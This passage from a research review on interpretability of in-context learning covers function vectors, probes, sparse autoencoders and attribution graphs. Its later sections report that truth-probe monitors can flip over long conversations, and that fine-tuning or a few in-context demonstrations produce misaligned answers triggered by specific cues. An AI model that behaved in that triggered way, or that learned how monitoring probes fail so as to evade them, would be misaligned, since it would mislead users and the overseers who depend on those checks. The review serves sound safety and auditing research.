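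Part of the advantage comes from where the operator acts. Earlier methods mainly took their vectors from the template, which includes separators such as "Sentiment:". When Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator to the template tokens in Qwen3-4B, translation accuracy stayed at 67%, but reversal accuracy fell from 39% to 8%. They also found the important sites by switching the operator off at one layer and token at a time. For capital letters, these sites were mostly at template tokens in a few layers. For reversal, they extended to the query's words, and for removing duplicates, they were mostly at answer tokens.

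In another experiment, they kept only the additive part, setting $w$ to 1 and refitting $b$. Accuracy fell to zero on all five word and sequence tasks, and they concluded that the additive part is insufficient. But function vectors, which are also purely additive, reached 94.5% on capital letters with the same model, so the result doesn't prove that additive vectors can't carry a task. The failure may come from adding a fixed shift at every layer and template token at once.

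Xiong and colleagues also argue that the operator reproduces what demonstrations do inside the model, because it helps little where demonstrations help little. The match is only approximate. On reversal with Llama-3.2-3B, the operator reached 31.3% accuracy and demonstrations reached 21.9%, but an exact copy of the demonstrations' effect could not have outperformed them. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, the operator scored 25.4%, below the model's scores with demonstrations (28.8%) and without them (27.6%), though chance could explain such small differences.

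### Function vectors depend on the format

The layout of a prompt can change a model's accuracy, and it also changes the function vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. They presented each relation to two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 to 72 billion parameters) as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

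In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors for the same relation had a cosine similarity close to zero between open and multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. If a function vector encoded the idea of an antonym, it should be much the same in every format.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They correlated these similarities with a table that has a 1 for pairs showing the same relation and a 0 for all other pairs. They call the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top five heads by this score and the top five by the function-vector score had no heads in common, and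 the top 20 had at most four in common.

To compare the effects of the two vectors, they wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation and two of translation into French. When the first relation was antonyms and the query was "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave 49% probability to the first fragment of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

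| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French words for "sweet", such as "sucré". The one from multiple-choice prompts made it start an answer such as "(d)". So a function vector encodes something closer to "give an antonym in this format", and labelling it "antonym" would miss much of its content. The concept vector was more consistent across formats, but it usually had smaller effects than the function vector when the formats matched.

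But concept vectors do not seem to drive in-context learning. They had little effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations of the relation, so they can strengthen a task already present but cannot introduce one. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they again found function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. The evidence is weaker for multiple-choice prompts than for open questions. Patching from French into English open questions raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.41 for the most effective head, but patching from open questions into multiple-choice ones raised it by at most 0.02.

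Concept-vector heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads apply it, or the concept-vector heads may form a backup circuit that the model does not normally need. Opiełka and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In either case, a component can represent a task clearly without controlling the answer.

### One wrong demonstration

In the experiments so far, the demonstrations either all agreed or were shuffled so that they showed nothing. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted a single demonstration and left the others correct. One task was to infer a mathematical operation from examples, and the other was to learn an invented vocabulary, in which "blimontar glemorax" might mean "red hat". Without demonstrations, the models could only guess, so pretraining could not supply the answer.

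One corrupted demonstration reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and the harm persisted when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would barely react to one bad demonstration in eight. If it starts without a preference between two rules and assumes, as in the earlier example, that one label in ten is wrong, seven demonstrations against one favour the majority rule by $9^6$, or over 500,000 to one. When the corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer usually followed the corrupted rule (81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B).

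To see where this happens, Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect each rule in the hidden states. The probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule from the early and middle layers on. They also used the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from an intermediate layer directly to the model's output step to see which token it makes most likely. Neither rule had a noticeable probability until the late layers, where both probabilities rose together. In one of these layers, the correct rule had a probability of 0.62 without corruption. With corruption, its probability was 0.52, and the corrupted rule's was 0.30.

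They propose that the conflict arises in one phase and that the model fails to resolve it in a later one, and they searched for the attention heads responsible. One group, which they call vulnerability heads, is mostly in early and middle layers. These heads attend strongly to a particular position in the list of demonstrations, and their output changes greatly when the demonstration there is corrupted. Susceptible heads are mostly in late layers. They are the heads whose support for the correct rule over the corrupted one falls most when one demonstration is wrong.

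The table shows how ablating 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind changed accuracy on corrupted prompts in the arithmetic task. The changes are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as a 10% increase.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6%, +4.9%, +8.5% | +10.3%, +8.4%, +8.2% | −0.9%, −2.3%, −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9%, +0.9%, +1.6% | +1.6%, +1.9%, +1.9% | −0.4%, −2.1%, −4.2% |
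| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0%, +11.1%, +8.2% | +0.9%, +4.3%, +1.3% | −0.7%, −2.2%, −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9%, +4.6%, +2.0% | +1.3%, +2.0%, +1.4% | −0.9%, −2.6%, −4.9% |

Ablating the selected heads nearly always increased accuracy, while ablating random heads always reduced it, so the selected heads do contribute to the errors. The paper highlights a gain of over 10%, but only two of the 24 results for selected heads are that large, and most of the others are below 5%. Ablation recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy, and much of how one bad example outweighs seven good ones remains unexplained.

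The improvement shows that susceptible heads make a wrong answer more likely when the model fails, but not that they resolve conflicts when it answers correctly. These heads seem to have a similar role in both tasks, since the tasks shared ten of the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. The tasks shared only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads, which suggests that the first phase depends more on the task.

### How training data selects a circuit

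In large models, it is hard to trace the whole computation from the demonstrations to the answer. Gibson and colleagues did this in a two-layer transformer trained to continue sequences made up of ten possible states. A table gave the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the training data came from $K$ different tables, so $K$ measures how diverse the data was. To find the circuits, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and recorded how much the prediction changed.

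When $K$ was large, the network developed an induction head, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself and so also works for new tables. When $K$ was small, it memorised the tables and learned to identify which of them had produced the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the second mechanism a task recognition head, and describe it with two equations:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

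The first attention layer and feedforward layer encode each pair of neighbouring states, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these codes into a task vector $\varphi_n$. The last feedforward layer combines this vector with the current state $s_n$ to produce the probabilities $\hat{\pi}_n$ for the next state. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence made with one table and copied it into a run on a sequence made with another. The network then predicted according to the first table. Researchers use the same test for function vectors in language models, but in this network the steps that produce the vector are also known.

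Suppose a sequence alternates between states B and C and then reaches A for the first time. An induction head has no earlier A to copy from. A task recognition head can identify the table from the moves between B and C and use what it has memorised about A. But if the table is new, the network will rely on a memorised one, which may be wrong.

With fewer than about 94 tables, the network memorised them without first developing an induction head. With more, it developed an induction head first. Up to an estimated 7,000 tables, it would eventually switch to memorisation if training continued long enough, and above that number it should keep the induction head. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the 7,000 from how long the switch took at smaller values of $K$.

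They explain the first threshold as a race between the memorising and generalising circuits. Nguyen and Reddy had argued in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* that these circuits are largely independent, but in the newer account, the circuit that predicts better early in training receives more of the training signal and the other stalls. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which table was in use raised it tenfold. The second threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the final feedforward network reduced this threshold by a factor of ten.

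Near the first threshold, chance determined which circuit a network developed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with $K = 94$ that differed only in their random seeds. Some developed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 training steps. An investigator therefore cannot always infer a model's mechanism from its architecture and training data. Gibson and colleagues adopted their experimental set-up from Park and colleagues, who conclude in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that claims about it may not hold in every setting.

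Finding a task vector also does not show whether a model recognised a familiar task or learned a new one. In the simplified model, which cannot form an induction head, the task vector could support generalisation as well as memorisation, but only with very diverse training data and a vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold one probability for every pair of the ten states. The network then predicted sequences from new tables about as well as an ideal predictor that estimates the probabilities from the sequence. When trained on few tables, the same design memorised them, even with a vector large enough to hold all 100 probabilities.

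## Internal representations that change as the prompt grows

Researchers who extract a function vector assume that the same pattern of activations will make the model perform the same task in a new prompt. Many other interpretability tools depend on a broader version of this assumption, that a direction in activation space means the same thing at the start of a prompt and thousands of tokens later. In-context learning works by changing activations, so the assumption needs testing.

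### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a hidden state. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model and records the hidden state $h$ for each. Logistic regression then finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ for which the score $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researcher can apply the probe to new text, for example to flag answers that the model represents as false.

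A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It approximates every hidden state $h_t$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary $D$, by minimising

$$\sum_t \Big( \|h_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big).$$

The columns of $D$ are directions called features, and $z_t$ records how active each feature is at token $t$. The penalty $R$ keeps most entries of $z_t$ at zero. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "optimism" or "slang".

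Each tool uses a single set of directions for every position in every prompt. If a model starts to use a direction differently partway through a conversation, the probe's output and the feature's name will both be wrong.

### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether context can change how a model represents familiar words. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then generated a random walk that moved from each word to one of its neighbours. The prompt for Llama-3.1-8B listed the words in the order the walk visited them, without showing the grid.

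They averaged the recent hidden states for each word and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. After enough words, the plot for the later layers looked like the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but in layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

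To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average hidden state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. Suppose four words form a line, apple–car–bird–water, and each hidden state is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 3. If they are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the sum is 14. (The formula counts each pair twice, so the energies are 6 and 28.)

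The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model can perform the task because it reorganises its representations.

The old representations sometimes persisted. When the seven days of the week were placed on a ring in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new order. A probe that read the ordinary order from the first two components might therefore have kept working while missing the structure the model had learned from the prompt.

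### A map or a by-product?

An induction circuit could solve the grid task without a map. If the current word is "apple", for example, the circuit could find an earlier "apple" and repeat the word that followed it. That word would always be a valid answer, because the walk only moves between neighbours. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, an article on the site ICLR Blogposts, tested this explanation by disabling attention heads in the same model.

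| Heads disabled | Probability given to valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Disabling the previous-token heads, which carry out the first step of an induction circuit, also disrupted the grid in the plot. Disabling the induction heads left the grid in place but made the model perform much worse, so the grid alone is not enough for the model to do the task.

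The article proposes that the grid appears because previous-token heads mix each word's representation with those of its neighbours. A ring of ten words shows how this works. Suppose the words start with unrelated vectors of length one, so the cosine similarity between any two is about zero. Adding the average of its two neighbours to each vector gives

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}).$$

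Neighbours now have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart have 0.17, and words further apart remain at zero. The vectors contain the shape of the ring, although nothing has used that shape to make a prediction. On the four-by-four grid, one round of mixing random vectors was enough to produce a clear grid in the plot.

Park and colleagues had considered and rejected copying as an explanation. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it answered correctly for any word it had already seen once, or twice, and neither curve matched the model's. With 25 words, the first curve reaches 98% after 100 tokens, whereas the model improved slowly at first and then faster. But this rules out only perfect copying, because an induction circuit that becomes more reliable with repetition would also improve more slowly.

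They also tried to show that the model uses the geometry by changing the first two principal components of the current word's hidden state to match those of another word on the ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. This is evidence that the components affect the prediction, which the researchers describe as "some" causal effect. But the model need not be using a map, because the same result would follow if the components partly encoded which word it had just read.

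The induction account also leaves a gap, because the article does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens when previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) challenges the account using prompts that mix segments of walks on a ring and a grid. It fits a model of the predictions in which one parameter sets how much a graph is penalized for complexity. According to the paper, induction heads should give a value near zero, but the results were inconsistent with that. This argument depends on the fitted model being right. A ring also has fewer links than a grid with the same number of words, so each link recurs more often, which might help an induction circuit.

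A better test would use a task that copying alone cannot solve. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the walk moves between hidden parent nodes and the model receives only a word drawn at random from each node's list. Two words can then be valid neighbours without having appeared next to each other.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that models' representations match the graph more closely as the context grows, but finds that models often cannot use these representations flexibly.

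### Truth over a conversation

Random walks are unlike the text a chatbot normally reads. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe for truth stays accurate in ordinary dialogue, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes/no questions and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They trained a probe on the hidden state at the answer token to tell the factual answer from the non-factual one. If the probe gives the factual answer to question $i$ a score of $\phi_i^+$ and the other answer $\phi_i^-$, the margin over a set of questions is

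$$\sum_i \big(\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-\big).$$

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin for other science questions turned negative, and a probe for ethics flipped too. Since the probe might have been tracking the answer the model was expected to give instead of the truth, they trained a new one on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, which required a direction that indicated the truth in both cases.

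The new probe still flipped in two longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the other, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers inserted them into its context as if it had. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but roughly unchanged for general facts. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern.

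| Accuracy on questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

Gemma's representations also flipped when it wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations moved back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier answers moved the margin far back towards the truth, but not above zero. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these quick reversals as role play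 rather than a lasting change in the model's beliefs.

The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved only somewhat after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. The changes in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 were similar to those in the 27-billion version but somewhat weaker, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Testing a probe only on small models may therefore make it seem more stable than it would be in larger ones.

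These experiments covered few conversations and did not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. The probe reads the hidden state after the answer is in the text, so changing that state could not change the answer. In a separate test, the researchers added a different direction to the hidden states before the answer. This made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but less likely to do so after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation.

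### A narrow probe or a changed representation?

A defender of probes could reply that the model represents truth the same way throughout, and that the probe failed because its training examples were too narrow. Suppose each hidden state contains two relevant numbers. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 for the answer that suits the model's current role and −2 for the other answer. The signs always agree in ordinary training examples, so those examples don't show which number indicates truth. If a probe weights the first number by 1 and the second by 2, a true answer in these examples scores $1 + 4 = 5$.

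When a conversation leads the model to favour false answers, a true answer scores $1 - 4 = -3$. The probe's score has flipped sign, but the first number still indicates the truth. Training on opposite-day prompts should fix this, because the two numbers have opposite signs there. That training would not help if the chakras conversation changed some third number that had tracked truth in both kinds of training example. Lampinen and colleagues' more robust probe was trained on only one unusual prompt, so the reply is still plausible after their results.

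To test this, researchers could collect many conversations, including role play, arguments, corrections and stories. They would train one probe on most of the conversations and test it on the rest. They would also train a separate probe within each test conversation and evaluate it on new questions from the same conversation.

| Probe trained on many other conversations | Probe trained in the same conversation | Likely explanation |
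|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | A stable direction exists, and the original probe was too narrow |
| Fails | Works | The information is still there, but in a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can no longer read the information, or it had too little data |

After the chakras conversation, the model answered every chakra question incorrectly, so a probe tested only on those questions could appear to detect truth by reading the model's preferred answer and reversing it. The test questions for each conversation should therefore include some that the model answers correctly and some that it gets wrong. The general-fact questions would help, since the model still answered 95% of them correctly.

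Two probes can also point in different directions by chance, so researchers should train several on separate samples from the same context and measure how much they differ. The second row of the table would be convincing only if probes from different conversations differed by clearly more than probes from the same context do. Each comparison should also use the same number of training examples.

If the explanation in the first row is right, a broader probe would solve the problem for the kinds of conversation tested. Until someone runs such a test, operators who monitor a chatbot with a truth probe cannot rely on the probe's accuracy in short prompts, whichever explanation is correct.

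### Separating context from new information

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that sparse autoencoders have the wrong assumptions about context built into their training objective. Minimising the loss given earlier is equivalent to Bayesian inference with the prior

$$p(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

Because the prior is a product with one factor per token, it treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token. Under this prior, the expected number of active features is also about the same at the end of a text as at the beginning.

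Neither assumption held for the hidden states of the two language models studied. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the next hidden state, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states grew steadily through the text. A sparse autoencoder can still capture context, since each hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens, but these assumptions do not encourage it to keep that information together in a consistent set of features.

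Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each hidden state into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new.

1. An attention layer compares the current hidden state with the earlier ones and forms a weighted combination of them. This gives the predictable part, $D z_{p,t}$.
2. The method subtracts the predictable part from the hidden state.
3. A sparse autoencoder describes the remainder as a combination of a few features, $D z_{n,t}$.
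4. Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer so that the two parts together reproduce the hidden state. The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part.

In a list of film reviews, the predictable part of the model's internal representation might reflect that the text is a list of reviews, and the new part might reflect the word "superb".

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reproduced hidden states about as well as the best ordinary sparse autoencoder, explaining 73% of the variance on stories compared with the autoencoder's 72%. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and different across events. In chat transcripts, it separated the user's text from the assistant's. Ordinary sparse autoencoders instead mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

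Lubana and colleagues also applied the method to Park and colleagues' graph task, using nine words. The predictable part clearly showed the graph, while ordinary sparse autoencoders showed it only partially. For four of the nine words, replacing the predictable part with another word's changed the next prediction as the graph would suggest. This edit did not work with any of the other methods.

The predictable part changes smoothly partly because the method computes it as a weighted average of earlier states, which tends to change slowly. The edits are stronger evidence that the predictable part captures something the model uses, but they failed for more than half of the words. The predictable part is also not sparse, so researchers cannot read it as a short list of named features. The method still assumes that the new parts are independent of one another, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge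 may be false.

### Features that detect and execute a task

Sparse autoencoders can still help explain in-context learning if researchers track where in the prompt each feature is active. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) does this in Gemma-1 2B for simple tasks such as antonyms and translation.

They began by breaking task vectors into features. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary hidden states did this poorly, producing more than ten features per vector on average, most of them irrelevant. They therefore adjusted the weights $\theta$ of the features to minimise

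$$L(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the model's loss on prompts without demonstrations after they add the reconstructed vector. The second term pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Across several models, this removed 50% to 80% of the features while preserving the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features were active just before the model carried out the task. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, an antonym feature was active at "and". In prompts of the form "hot → cold", about 90% of these task-execution features' activity was at the arrows. Adding just one of these features to a prompt without demonstrations usually improved performance on one task or a group of related tasks.

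Kharlapenko and colleagues next looked for the features that activate them. A sparse feature circuit is a graph of features connected by their effects on one another. To build one, researchers set a feature to a different value, estimate how much the model's loss changes, and keep the features with large effects. Kharlapenko and colleagues treated the same feature as a separate node at each type of token, such as an arrow or an answer. They also measured the loss on every demonstration except the first, because the loss on the last answer alone depended too heavily on copying.

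The resulting circuit contained task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where the text has just completed an instance of the task. Disabling them also disabled the task-execution features. This goes further than work on function vectors because it connects the demonstrations to the task representation they produce.

The approach handles differences between types of token better than changes over the course of the prompt. It adds up a feature's effects over all the arrows in the prompt, so if a feature helps at the first arrow and does equal harm at the eighth, the two effects cancel. Calculating the effects separately for each demonstration would reveal the change.

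### Combining demonstrations with steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction $d$ to its hidden states, multiplied by a chosen strength $m$. A common way to find $d$ is to average the hidden states over prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the Bayesian account of in-context learning to include steering. In their model, steering changes the prior probability of a concept, and demonstrations add evidence for it:

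$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $c$ is the target concept, such as a narcissistic personality, and $c'$ is its absence. The constant $b$ comes from the model's original prior, $a$ measures the effect of steering, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new demonstration adds less evidence than the one before.

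Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 36 demonstrations to reach even odds, because $\sqrt{36} = 6$. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, it needs 16. With 25 demonstrations, the same steering raises the probability of the target behaviour from 27% to 73%. A moderate change in steering or in the number of demonstrations can therefore change the probability a lot near the transition and very little elsewhere.

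Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations of five personas, including psychopathic and nihilistic ones. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. This is impressive for a formula with so few parameters, but many smooth S-shaped curves would correlate well with such data.

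The formula assumes that steering has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. This assumption fails in Lampinen and colleagues' result for chakras, where the same steering direction had opposite effects before and after the conversation. They used a different model, direction and set of questions, so the results do not directly conflict. But an operator who measures the effect of steering in short prompts cannot assume that it will simply add to the effect of a long conversation. The formula also depends only on the number of demonstrations, not their order.

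### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph traces how features contributed to one output. Its nodes include the active features, the prompt tokens and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the method makes these effects linear by replacing the feedforward layers with sparse components called transcoders and holding the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run.

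The second step leaves out part of in-context learning. Suppose an attention head reads two labels in a sentiment prompt, "positive" with a value of 1 and "negative" with a value of −1. For the query "I laughed from start to finish", it gives them attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so its output is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The graph shows contributions of 0.8 from "positive" and −0.2 from "negative". For an unfavourable review, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, which would make the output −0.6 with the same labels and values.

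The words of the query determined the answer by changing the attention weights. Because the graph treats those weights as frozen, it has no edge for this effect. It shows what the head copied, but not why the head attended to that label. The graph has the same limitation for an induction head, which mainly works by finding the right earlier token.

Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, an attempt to include attention. These transcoders take in the hidden states for the whole context and predict a layer's output. Each feature moves information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and these mixtures can show how several heads work together. But the method doesn't explain the attention patterns, which it takes from the original model.

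Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the patterns through interactions between features and add this information to attribution graphs. The algebra of attention makes such a breakdown possible. If the hidden state at the current token is a sum of features $\sum_i f_i d_i$, and the one at an earlier token is $\sum_j g_j d_j$, the attention score between them (before scaling) is

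$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the query and key vectors. Any constant or reconstruction error adds further terms. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each token. For an induction head, a large term might pair "the current token is A" with "the previous token was A". For the sentiment head, it might pair a feature for praise in the query with one for praise in an earlier review.

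The softmax computes each attention weight from the scores for all the tokens, so a high score alone does not explain a high weight. To explain why the head attended to "positive", an investigator also has to look at the terms that made the score for "negative" lower.

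## Auditing behaviour that a model picks up after release

Developers usually test a language model before release, but afterwards the same weights process conversations, documents and search results that no tester has seen, and any of these can change how the model behaves. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accounts for this by defining misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. By this definition, the same weights can be misaligned in some contexts but not others.

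### What a clean audit covers

A model's weights determine how it responds to every possible prompt, but nobody can yet read those responses from the weights, so auditors have to choose prompts and run them. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent tests, auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below about 0.4% for prompts of that kind, but this limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt.

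Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On eight standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data, the rate rose to 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code.

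Further training on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat did not remove the problem either. The models did well on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. An auditor who compared the weights from before and after fine-tuning could see that they had changed, but would still have to work out which prompts trigger the behaviour.

Checking the training data can also miss behaviour that a model picks up after release. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their original context. The models then behaved the same way in contexts where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.

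### Comparing weights and comparing contexts

When fine-tuning causes an unwanted behaviour, an investigator who has the original and fine-tuned weights can run the same prompt through both models and see where their activations diverge. The original model can also help predict where the fine-tuned one will misbehave. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 chat prompts were from the centre of the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure is based on harmfulness scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and on the best layer for each model, so single prompts are probably harder to predict.

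Fine-tuning may also build on something the original model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that are present in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight updates left it at 26.6%. Adding them to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

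The paper reports that four unrelated kinds of training data share these directions. Li and colleagues found less in common between fine-tuned models. In one model family, the misalignment directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a direction found in one fine-tuned model will explain another.

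When a prompt causes the behaviour, the weights don't change, so the investigator's evidence is the recorded tokens and the activations that can be recomputed from them. The useful comparison is between contexts, such as those with and without a particular document. Explaining behaviour caused by a prompt is a separate question from explaining behaviour caused by fine-tuning, and the answers may differ. When Li and colleagues used prompts to make models adopt a harmful persona, distance to the fine-tuning data no longer predicted which answers would be harmful.

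### Misaligned answers from eight examples

Emergent misalignment can also come from demonstrations in a prompt, as Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and shows that instructions to prioritise the context strengthen the effect.

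Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful text alone is enough. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight examples of risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, with the same wording presented either as demonstrations or as excerpts from documents. They repeated this with ten separate sets of examples per subject, each time asking 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice.

With demonstrations, 30.6% of answers were misaligned for finance and 32.3% for sports, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% with documents. Some questions touched on money or physical risk, but the gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to the advice. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found slightly more misalignment after financial demonstrations than Opus did (31.3% compared with 27.5% on the same sample).

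A further experiment used one set of financial examples and varied only how the prompt presented them.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
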